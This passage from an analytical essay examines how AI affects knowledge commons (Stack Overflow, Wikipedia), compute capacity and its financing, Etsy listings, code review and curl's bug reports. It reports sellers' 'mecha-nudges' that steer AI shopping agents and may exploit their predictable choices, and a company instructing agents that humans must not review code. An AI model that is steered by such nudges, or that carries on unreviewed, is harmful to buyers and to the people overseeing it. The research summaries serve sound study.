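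The later decline was much larger. The figures below come from the site's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database contains 1,442 Stack Overflow questions from July 2026, 99.3 per cent fewer than from the peak month, March 2014. It omits deleted questions, which are probably more numerous for the early years, so the true fall may be slightly larger.

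There is no good comparison group for these later years, because capable models have since become available in Russia and China and have improved at mathematics. As a rough alternative, extending the 2020 to 2022 decline in a straight line gives about 560,000 questions in 2025, and extending the gentler 2016 to 2022 decline gives about 910,000. The actual number was 80 to 88 per cent lower than these projections. By this estimate, the older decline could account for between a third and two thirds of the drop since 2022, but it would not have left the site with almost no new questions.

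The site's reputation for hostile moderation is one likely cause of the older decline. PPC Land cites research in which 49 per cent of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or given unexplained negative votes.

### Which questions and which people

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions people stopped asking. They sampled 30 questions a day about the programming language Python, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They used a language model to sort the 54,600 questions by difficulty and checked its results against questions whose difficulty four people had agreed on.

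Basic questions fell from 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from about 15 to 54 per cent. The share of easy questions fell mainly in subjects that had been common on the site before the release. Across 30 programming languages, those that had the most questions before the release tended to lose the most. People seem to have switched to AI fastest in subjects where it had the most material from the site to learn from.

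These are shares of a shrinking total. If Python questions declined as much as questions on the rest of the site, the number of advanced questions also fell, by roughly 90% between November 2022 and December 2025.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compares users who had mostly asked questions with users who had mostly answered them, over the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. The regular answerers wrote fewer answers after the release. The regular askers asked less and, on average, answered more, partly because those who had answered least stopped answering. The askers' answers also became more like ChatGPT's, and the people who had posted the questions accepted a smaller share of them. A count of answers may therefore understate how much useful knowledge the site has lost.

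### Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that AI has driven away its editors is weak. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write versions of 2,206 popular and fairly new articles. They compared the articles it could imitate well with those it could not, over the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. In the first six months of an article's life, the articles it could imitate well did worse than the others by about 29,000 views and 7 edits a month. The difference in views was clear, but the difference in edits could be due to chance. Both gaps opened mainly because views and edits of the other articles rose.

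Edits to English Wikipedia peaked around 2007, long before ChatGPT, and monthly edits to articles have since fallen by about 55 per cent. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT changed activity on the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy. Edits to the policy pages dropped by 22 per cent relative to article edits when ChatGPT appeared, but the researchers found no lasting change in the trend. Because they used article edits as the baseline, they could not have detected a decline that affected both kinds of edits equally.

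The fall in Wikipedia's readers is easier to see. Human page views from March to August 2025 were 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites an outside estimate that monthly visits fell by 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025. It attributes much of this fall to younger people's habits and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

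*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared posting from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. It found no decline in Reddit's programming forums, but questions about the same subjects fell markedly on Stack Overflow.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social ties. People go to Stack Overflow mainly for answers, which a chatbot can give them, while people on Reddit also come to talk to one another. This is plausible, but the two sites also differ in other ways, and the data cover less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, which draws on a survey of 217 people and 11 interviews. Participants used AI for convenience but still turned to communities when questions were complex or ambiguous,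 or when trust mattered. Wikipedia's editors have another advantage because they can write an article without waiting for a request.

Contact with other people also affects who contributes later. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow. Of the users who received one or two, 18.4 per cent answered somebody else's question within four weeks, compared with 16.3 per cent of the others. Much of the effect seems to have arisen because the upvotes drew attention to the questions, which helped them get answered, and users who had received help were then more likely to give it.

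This is positive feedback, and it can also drive a decline. When answerers leave, fewer newcomers get help and fewer go on to help others. A question-and-answer site may need a minimum number of active members, like the bacteria that survive only when enough of them make the liquid alkaline.

### A simple model of the archive

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose people would add c useful answers a year without AI, AI replaces a share s of them, and a fraction d of the existing answers goes out of date each year. The stock of useful answers, A, changes at the rate

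dA/dt = c(1 − s) − dA

and settles at

A = c(1 − s)/d

If c is one million and d is 0.1, the stock without AI is 10 million answers. With s = 0.75, the stock eventually settles at 2.5 million. After three years, though, it is still about 8.1 million, and it takes about seven years to fall halfway to the new level. Models trained on the archive would lose little at first, so their present quality is a poor predictor of the eventual damage.

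The share s need not stay constant. If an outdated archive makes AI less useful, some people will go back to asking one another. If s is 0.75 when the archive is full and falls in proportion to the archive's size, the archive settles at 57 per cent of its former level, compared with 25 per cent if s stays at 0.75.

A shrinking archive could also further discourage people from contributing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discuss a model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people need shared general knowledge to make good use of what they work out for themselves. As the shared stock shrinks, their own effort benefits them less, and they may contribute still less. The stock can then have both a high and a low stable level, and a rise in AI accuracy can move it from the high level to the low one. Kallel and El Louadi stress that this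 happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and nobody has measured how sharply they do.

### Whether the loss matters to AI

The knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. Programmers now ask chatbots their questions, and AI companies can learn from the conversations where their terms allow it. A chat often shows whether a suggestion worked, because the user comes back with an error message if it didn't. But it usually lacks an expert's answer, and no community checks it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that these data belong to the company that runs the chatbot. The leading companies could therefore keep a good supply of data while the public and any new competitors lost theirs.

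The site may have lost mostly questions that added little. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports on Sharma and Li's study of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by about 10,669 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by about 1,672. This was good for the archive, but their data end in 2023. By July 2026, the whole site received fewer questions a month than that increase.

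Perhaps models no longer need programmers' answers. A model can write code, run it and learn from the result, much as DeepSeek used checked answers for training. It can also read a new tool's documentation, and PPC Land reports that Google now offers about 40 million documents in a form made for machines. Coding models have kept improving while activity on Stack Overflow has collapsed, which suggests that these substitutes work well for programming. They would help less in fields without reliable checks, and they don't help people who relied on the public archive themselves.

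### Blocking, licences and payment

The owners of these sites have tried to control or charge for access. A site can block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, only if it recognises them. Pew Research Center reports that crawlers and other programs viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. Some are disguised as human visitors, and Computing reports that an apparent surge of readers from Brazil turned out to be bots. Blocking bots would ease the load on Wikipedia's servers, but people would still have to write the articles.

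Other owners sell access to their content. Stack Overflow signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, but its bargaining power is limited because its users' posts are licensed for anyone to reuse on certain conditions. Reddit, which is in a stronger position, sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged unauthorised use of its content for training. According to PPC Land, Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

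This money goes to the companies that own the sites, not to the people who wrote the posts. It could still increase contributions if the owners spent it on better moderation or attracting new members, but there is no evidence yet that it has. In the simple model, with AI replacing three quarters of contributions, c would have to quadruple to restore the old stock. Even the upvotes in the experiment raised the chance that a user would answer a question by only 13 per cent.

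The deals can also discourage contributors. Pang and colleagues describe protests by Stack Overflow users over the OpenAI partnership and anger at Reddit's charges for access. Wachs and colleagues cite a study of the photography site Unsplash, where contributors uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures were added to an AI training set.

So far, licensing has mainly divided the income from knowledge people had already contributed. Burtch and colleagues warn that falling participation may undermine the licensing agreements, since an AI company has less reason to keep paying for a site where few people post.

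## Computing power: whether AI use pays for more AI

The closest AI counterpart to carrying capacity is computing power, which limits how many copies of a trained model can run. The relevant part of it is inference capacity, the computing power available for running trained models as opposed to training them. As with the deer and their plants, we divide the supply by what each member of the population needs:

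agents that can run at once = inference capacity / computation each agent needs

Suppose a company's chips can do 1,000 units of computation a second and each agent needs 10, so 100 agents can run. If the supply grows 2.5-fold to 2,500 units and engineers halve each agent's need to 5, the carrying capacity grows fivefold to 500 agents.

### What one agent needs

The computing power an agent needs depends heavily on how much text is in its context. The research group Epoch AI calculated this in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) for Kimi K2.6, a freely available model with a trillion weights, running on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. For each new token (a word or part of a word), a rack has to fetch 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. All the agents on the rack share that fetch, so each agent's share of that time is small when the rack is busy.

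For each token an agent writes, the rack must also fetch stored results for that agent's context. Agents cannot share these results, which take up about 0.27 gigabytes for a context of 8,500 tokens and grow in proportion to its length, reaching about 4 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Memory therefore often limits the number of agents before computing speed does.

Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 real tests and applied it to Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for about 570 million agents in the first case and 14 million in the second. A population of agents can therefore lower its own carrying capacity by moving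 to tasks with longer inputs, even if the number of chips stays the same.

Efficiency gains, however, reduce the computing power an agent needs. A deer needs a minimum amount of food, but nobody knows how little computing power an agent could run on. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

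### How fast capacity is growing

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

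The estimate starts from the number of chips each company sold. Most companies do not publish this number, so Epoch AI often infers it by dividing revenue by an estimated average price. For Amazon it relies mainly on the company's own disclosures, and for Huawei on outside analysts. It then multiplies the number of each kind of chip by its top speed at a standard type of arithmetic and adds up the results. The uncertainty is moderate for the best-documented chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 chips of two related models in the last quarter of 2024, with a likely range of 580,000 to 797,000.

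Top speed is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can run, since it ignores memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined this index with the sales figures. Across all chips sold to date, the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power, the raw supply in the formula above, rose 2.6-fold. The raw computation that each agent ties up fell by a factor of about 1.8, because newer chips suit the work better. Epoch AI expects the pace of growth to slow.

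Individual comparisons can show much larger gains. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in Nvidia's own tests, a new GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 ran 1.4. The gain was 41-fold per chip and about 24-fold per megawatt. But this was one workload on Nvidia's best hardware, and most of the world's chips are older.

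Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could be running by the end of 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build from projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips require, then multiplied by the number of agents per chip. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion running a cheaper one, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Delays in building data centres could mean these numbers are reached later.

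### Capacity can grow without the agents paying for it

In the proposed loop, agents do paid work, revenue rises, companies buy more chips and power, and more agents run. A simple model illustrates why growth in capacity alone is weak evidence for it. Let K be the number of agents that the hardware can run and N the number running. Each agent earns a dollars a year towards new hardware after other costs, investors and lenders add I dollars a year, the hardware for one agent costs h dollars, and it lasts L years. Then

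dK/dt = (aN + I)/h − K/L

Suppose 100 agents use all the available hardware. The hardware costs $10,000 per agent and lasts five years, so a fifth of it wears out each year.

| Yearly contribution per agent | Outside money per year | Places bought | Places worn out | Change in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | none | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| $1,500 | none | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| $1,500 | $500,000 | 65 | 20 | +45 |

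Capacity grows fastest in the third case, where the agents do not earn enough to replace their own hardware and outside funding pays for the growth. Similarly, a landowner can enlarge a deer herd by borrowing money for hay and hoping to sell venison later, even though the deer have not improved the range. If the loan stops before the venison sells, the herd shrinks.

With no outside money and all the hardware in use, capacity grows only if a/h is greater than 1/L. So the loop is self-sustaining only if an agent's hardware earns more over its working life than its replacement costs.

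### The evidence for each link

Li and Bye put the leading AI developers' recent revenue growth at about fivefold a year, faster than any company of their size has grown before. It is less clear how much of this revenue comes from agents rather than ordinary chatbots. IT-Online, citing OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, reports that programming rose from 11 to about 50 per cent of queries in a year. *Rise of the Machines* (Duprey, 2026) puts agents' token use at five times that of humans. Token counts overstate agents' share of revenue, though, because an agent may reread the same long files many times, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed.

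Some of the fastest growth in AI use brings in no income. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the researchers' use at customer prices, but the user is OpenAI itself. Some paying customers are also still experimenting, and a firm that tries agents for a year and then cancels adds as much to this year's revenue as one that finds them indispensable.

The link from revenue to chips is less direct. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, close to the growth rate of the leading developers' revenue. We would expect this pattern if income from AI were paying for computing power, but also if investors were giving more money to companies with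 fast-growing sales.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. These companies could buy chips before AI agents had earned much because they had profits from advertising, shopping and older software.

More chips make it possible to run more agents, but owners also use chips for other things, such as training. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI, and its likely uses include image generators and systems that recommend products or videos. In one calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the total serves paying users, which they call a conservative assumption.

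There is better evidence that computing power was the limiting resource in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at a fixed price was growing roughly tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes, which cover models of unknown and changing size. But Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy hours and encouraged them to use its models at quieter times, which a company with idle chips has no reason to do.

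If the shortage ends, the amount of work that customers want done and can check will limit the number of agents at work. Additional chips would then sit idle.

### Revenue against spending

Companies are investing much more than the leading developers earn in revenue. Li and Bye project that this revenue will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. That growth implies annual rates of about $40 billion at the end of 2025 and $200 billion at the end of 2026, so the developers would take in roughly $100 billion over the whole of 2026.

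For the same year, Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion, seven times the developers' revenue.

This comparison is too harsh, because buildings and chips last for years and some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. Spread over five years, the $740 billion comes to about $148 billion a year. The developers' revenue for 2026 would not cover that, even before the cost of electricity, staff and training, although revenue at the rate they should reach by the end of the year would. But the companies will also have to pay for what they buy in 2027.

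The developers' revenue is growing faster than capital spending. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so their capital spending rose about 1.8-fold while the developers' revenue rose fivefold. If both trends continued, revenue would catch up with capital spending in 2028, at about $2.5 trillion a year.

Until then, much of the money has to come from elsewhere. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, by the third quarter. A company that spends more on capital than its operations bring in has negative free cash flow and must use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that Alphabet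 and Meta had reached that point by October. The $3 trillion in the title covers future spending by all five companies, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

Li and Bye also calculate that if 20 per cent of the planned hardware served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. That is several times the revenue that even fivefold growth would produce by the end of 2027. The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much capacity is coming than as a forecast of income, because prices would probably fall long before customers bought that much. Li and Bye themselves say there could be a glut of agents.

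### AI that improves its own supply

Agents could also raise their carrying capacity without earning anything, by designing better chips, speeding up code or making models cheaper to run. This is closer to what the leaf-cutter ants do, because the work itself enlarges the supply.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives some of the clearest measurements. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. It sped up an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also simplified a circuit in a future Google chip.

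Here we know that AI caused the gain, because Google compared the code before and after. But the gain was small. If all of the recovered 0.7 per cent went to running agents, a company that could run 1,000 agents could then run about 1,007. By comparison, purchases of new chips raised the world's raw computing power by 160 per cent over the year to mid-2026. Models have improved a lot since AlphaEvolve appeared, so the gains from AI-written code may now be larger.

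Models can also reduce the computing power that other models need. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Epoch AI estimates that this yields 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens overall from the same chips. DeepSeek used a large model's checked answers to train smaller ones, which need less hardware to do the same work. Human engineers designed both methods and used AI as a component, so the gains do not show that agents discovered how to economise.

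The total fall in costs is much larger than any of these gains. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. People, AI systems and better chips have all contributed, and nobody has worked out each one's share. OpenAI's researchers are using agents more, which suggests that AI's share is rising, but their usage measures how much work the agents do rather than how much computing power they save.

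Cheaper models do not always bring in more money for chips. If the price per token halves and customers buy three times as many, revenue rises by half. If they buy only 1.5 times as many, revenue falls by a quarter. The number of agents can rise in both cases, but the price cut helps pay for further expansion only in the first.

### Shortages, power and local votes

Several kinds of negative feedback oppose the growth, and the most immediate is the price of parts. Fast memory and the specialised packaging that places it next to the processor, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. When memory makers devote more of their factories to AI, they have less capacity for other customers. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Samsung had raised the prices of some ordinary memory chips by up to 60 per cent in two months. High prices also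 encourage manufacturers to build more factories, so this feedback may weaken after a few years.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York state. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid for promising to be available. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after that. Growing demand from data centres was a major cause of the increase, though plant closures and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

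A company that buys a chip gets the use of it, so buying chips does not lead to the free riding that ruined the simulated orchards. The power grid is more like a common-pool resource, because each new data centre raises costs for other companies and for households. Households can respond by voting. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

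Local votes can't cap the national total, because developers can build in another town, but the votes can make building slower and more expensive. This matters most in the United States, where about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Two days after the votes, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent in a day and ended about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

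A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money, because they have to sell more shares to raise the same amount and lenders may ask for higher interest. The effect on the number of agents comes later, since the fall does not switch off existing chips and companies had already ordered much of the hardware now arriving. Long construction times and 30-year leases create a risk of overshooting, as a slow environment did in the games with a changing resource. Companies could still be adding capacity well after it has become clear that customers will not pay for it.

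### Which parts of the loop are shown

Chip sales and company accounts show that customers pay for AI and that new chips let more agents run. Before-and-after tests show that AI has made some of the code it runs on more efficient. The evidence that the agents' own income pays for the expansion is much weaker. Based on the figures for 2026, the leading developers' revenue could have covered only a small part of the year's investment, even if they had spent all of that revenue on chips. Most of the rest depends on income that companies expect to earn later.

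That expectation could still prove right. Expected income can cause real growth, and agents' early earnings are one reason investors expect more. In this weaker sense, agents are already helping to raise their own carrying capacity, because their earnings encourage people to pay for it in advance. When outside money becomes scarce, it will be clearer whether agents can sustain that capacity. If companies keep replacing and adding hardware with what customers pay, the loop works without the loans, but if capacity starts to shrink, investors were paying for most of it.

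## Markets and software adapting to AI agents

Agents need computing power and work that people want done. Much of that work takes place in online markets and shared software, which people change once agents start using them. Some changes keep agents out, while others make them more useful, so that using more of them becomes worthwhile.

### Product listings on Etsy

Shopping agents read product listings and recommend or buy what they find. Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, gets many of its visitors from ChatGPT and was the first platform to let people buy its products inside ChatGPT. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) tests whether Etsy's listings have changed in ways that affect such agents. It defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. A change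 with this effect counts even if the seller did not intend it, as when a seller copies a successful rival's wording.

Frey and Ethayarajh measured how well a listing's text predicts an AI model's decision about it.

1. GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, read each listing and either selected it or passed.
2. A smaller model learned to predict these decisions from the text, and a second copy learned to predict them without it.
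3. The information in the text, in bits, is log₂(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the copies with and without the text gave to the actual decision.

The researchers balanced the two decisions, so q is about 0.5 and a listing can contain at most 1 bit. A listing that lets the first copy assign a probability of 80 per cent to the actual decision contains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits.

Listings from before ChatGPT's release averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, which is 40 per cent of the possible increase. The typical probability the model assigned to the actual decision rose from about 78 to 86 per cent. The measure was flat before the release, jumped just after it, and then fell back. It rose again after October 2024, when ChatGPT Search began to read live listings.

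More predictable decisions do not necessarily mean more sales. The word "junk" made decisions more predictable because it made rejection easier to foresee.

Several checks count against simpler explanations. When GPT-5-mini rewrote old listings, the measure rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished prose explains little of the change. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no change, and neither did listings for art, whose buyers tend to dislike AI. Listings for electronics changed more than average. In a survey, people found the newer listings about as informative as the older ones.

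The data are observational, and Frey and Ethayarajh accept that they cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers meant to steer agents. All the listings also come from one November 2025 snapshot, so the older ones are those sellers had kept for about three years or more. These may differ from the listings that sellers removed, although the flat trend before ChatGPT's release suggests that any difference matters little.

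Sellers may have a reason to keep making these changes. Among newer listings that the model selected, each extra bit was associated with 82 per cent more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales. The figure fell to about 16 per cent after the researchers controlled for the seller and the listing's age. But they did not count the agents using Etsy or test whether buyers got better products, so we don't know whether the changes allow the market to support more agents. Sellers may also find it easy to exploit agents whose choices are predictable.

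### Software arranged for agents

Some website owners now publish versions of their pages for programs to read. The news site It's FOSS offers a plain-text copy of *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (Rudra, 2026). The copy opens with the address of an index file, llms.txt, which an agent can use to find the site's other pages without working through its menus.

In this case, people adapted the site for programs. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, make the stronger claim that coding agents are "niche constructors". Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they say reshapes the code it works on in ways that help its own later work. They report that its longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but they do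 not measure whether one agent's changes made the code easier for the next agent to work on.

In another, more concrete example, agents made 110 improvements in 12 hours to nanochat, a small public project for training language models. This is the kind of code that produces models, but nanochat reproduces a model from 2019, and commercial developers use their own code.

Agents change software a great deal. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that labelled about 90 per cent of its proposed code changes as AI-made by April 2026. Adopting AI raised the number of changes a developer proposed by about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. So the state of the software seems to affect how much AI can do. But the newer projects also used more modern technology,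 which people may have chosen for reasons unrelated to AI. A direct test of niche construction would give the same agent similar tasks in code maintained by agents and in code maintained by people.

### Human review as a limiting resource

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

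| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, people still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The company had slightly increased its supply of human attention and greatly reduced the amount each change used, much as a range can support more deer if each one eats less.

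People disagree about how far this can go. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has gone furthest, instructing its agents that humans must not review code.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-made changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. As with the Stack Overflow archive, these early results would miss slower damage, such as defects that take months to appear or a gradual loss of the developers' understanding of their own code.

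Despite the shortage of reviewers, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. But the company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on its use, so other companies may reach their limits sooner.

### More software without more users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effects of AI from writing code to releasing it, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may use it privately.

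With all the tools combined, developers recorded 180 per cent more code changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but made only 30 per cent more releases. Eastwood notes in the MIT Sloan summary *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for the most independent agents, which cannot release software directly.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this work is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. To illustrate, suppose that code, c, and human effort, h, both start at 1 and matter equally. Output at that stage is then

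(½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both code and human effort would double output. More agents therefore add little output unless they can also take over the later stages.

Users may be scarce too. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, estimated from downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where agents may be more valuable.

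If people do not use the additional apps, the apps will earn little money to pay for more agents, and demand rather than computing power could limit the number of agents.

### The reports that flooded curl

Agents can also take up the time of people who did not choose to use them. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, paying people who found security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, describes what followed in *The pressure* and other posts.

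The bounty uncovered 87 vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. At first, more than 15 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities were real, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5 per cent, largely because people submitted plausible but false reports generated with AI.

curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for such schemes, to GitHub. The flow of reports fell substantially. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne because GitHub's tools did not suit it, but it did not bring back the rewards. Removing the money probably helped, though the change of platform may have contributed. Money is not the whole explanation for the flood, because other projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase in reports.

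The reports returned around March, and this time most were good. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they are typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed. By midyear, more than one arrived each day, about twice the 2025 rate. During an October surge, there were about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a curl security team of seven that received three or four reports a week, each taking hours or days to assess. If we assume four hours per report, the team needed about 14 hours a week. Ten reports a day would take 280 hours a week, which is full-time work for all seven people.

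The October surge led curl to change its rules again. Since 26 October, people must submit reports of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Outsiders can now help assess the reports and write the advisories, which increases the attention available. To reduce the demand on that attention, curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not AI helped write them. As of late October, curl still offered no rewards under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and asked people not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

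curl has not shut AI out, however. It uses AI to review its own code, and it asked Anthropic to scan the project for flaws. On 5 November, the scanner sent a single message with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). It rated 44 of them as low severity and suggested patches for many.

Agents have therefore made curl safer while exhausting its maintainers. The maintainers' time is a common-pool resource, because anyone can send a report with little effort and each report leaves less time for the others. Working patches would reduce the time each report takes. Fixing old bugs leaves fewer for later agents to find, so the flood of reports may eventually subside, but in October Stenberg expected it to last at least several more months.

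curl's experience does not mean that agents are driving people out of open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, find that coding agents are changing how people take part in these projects without displacing them.

### How the mix of agents changes which one does well

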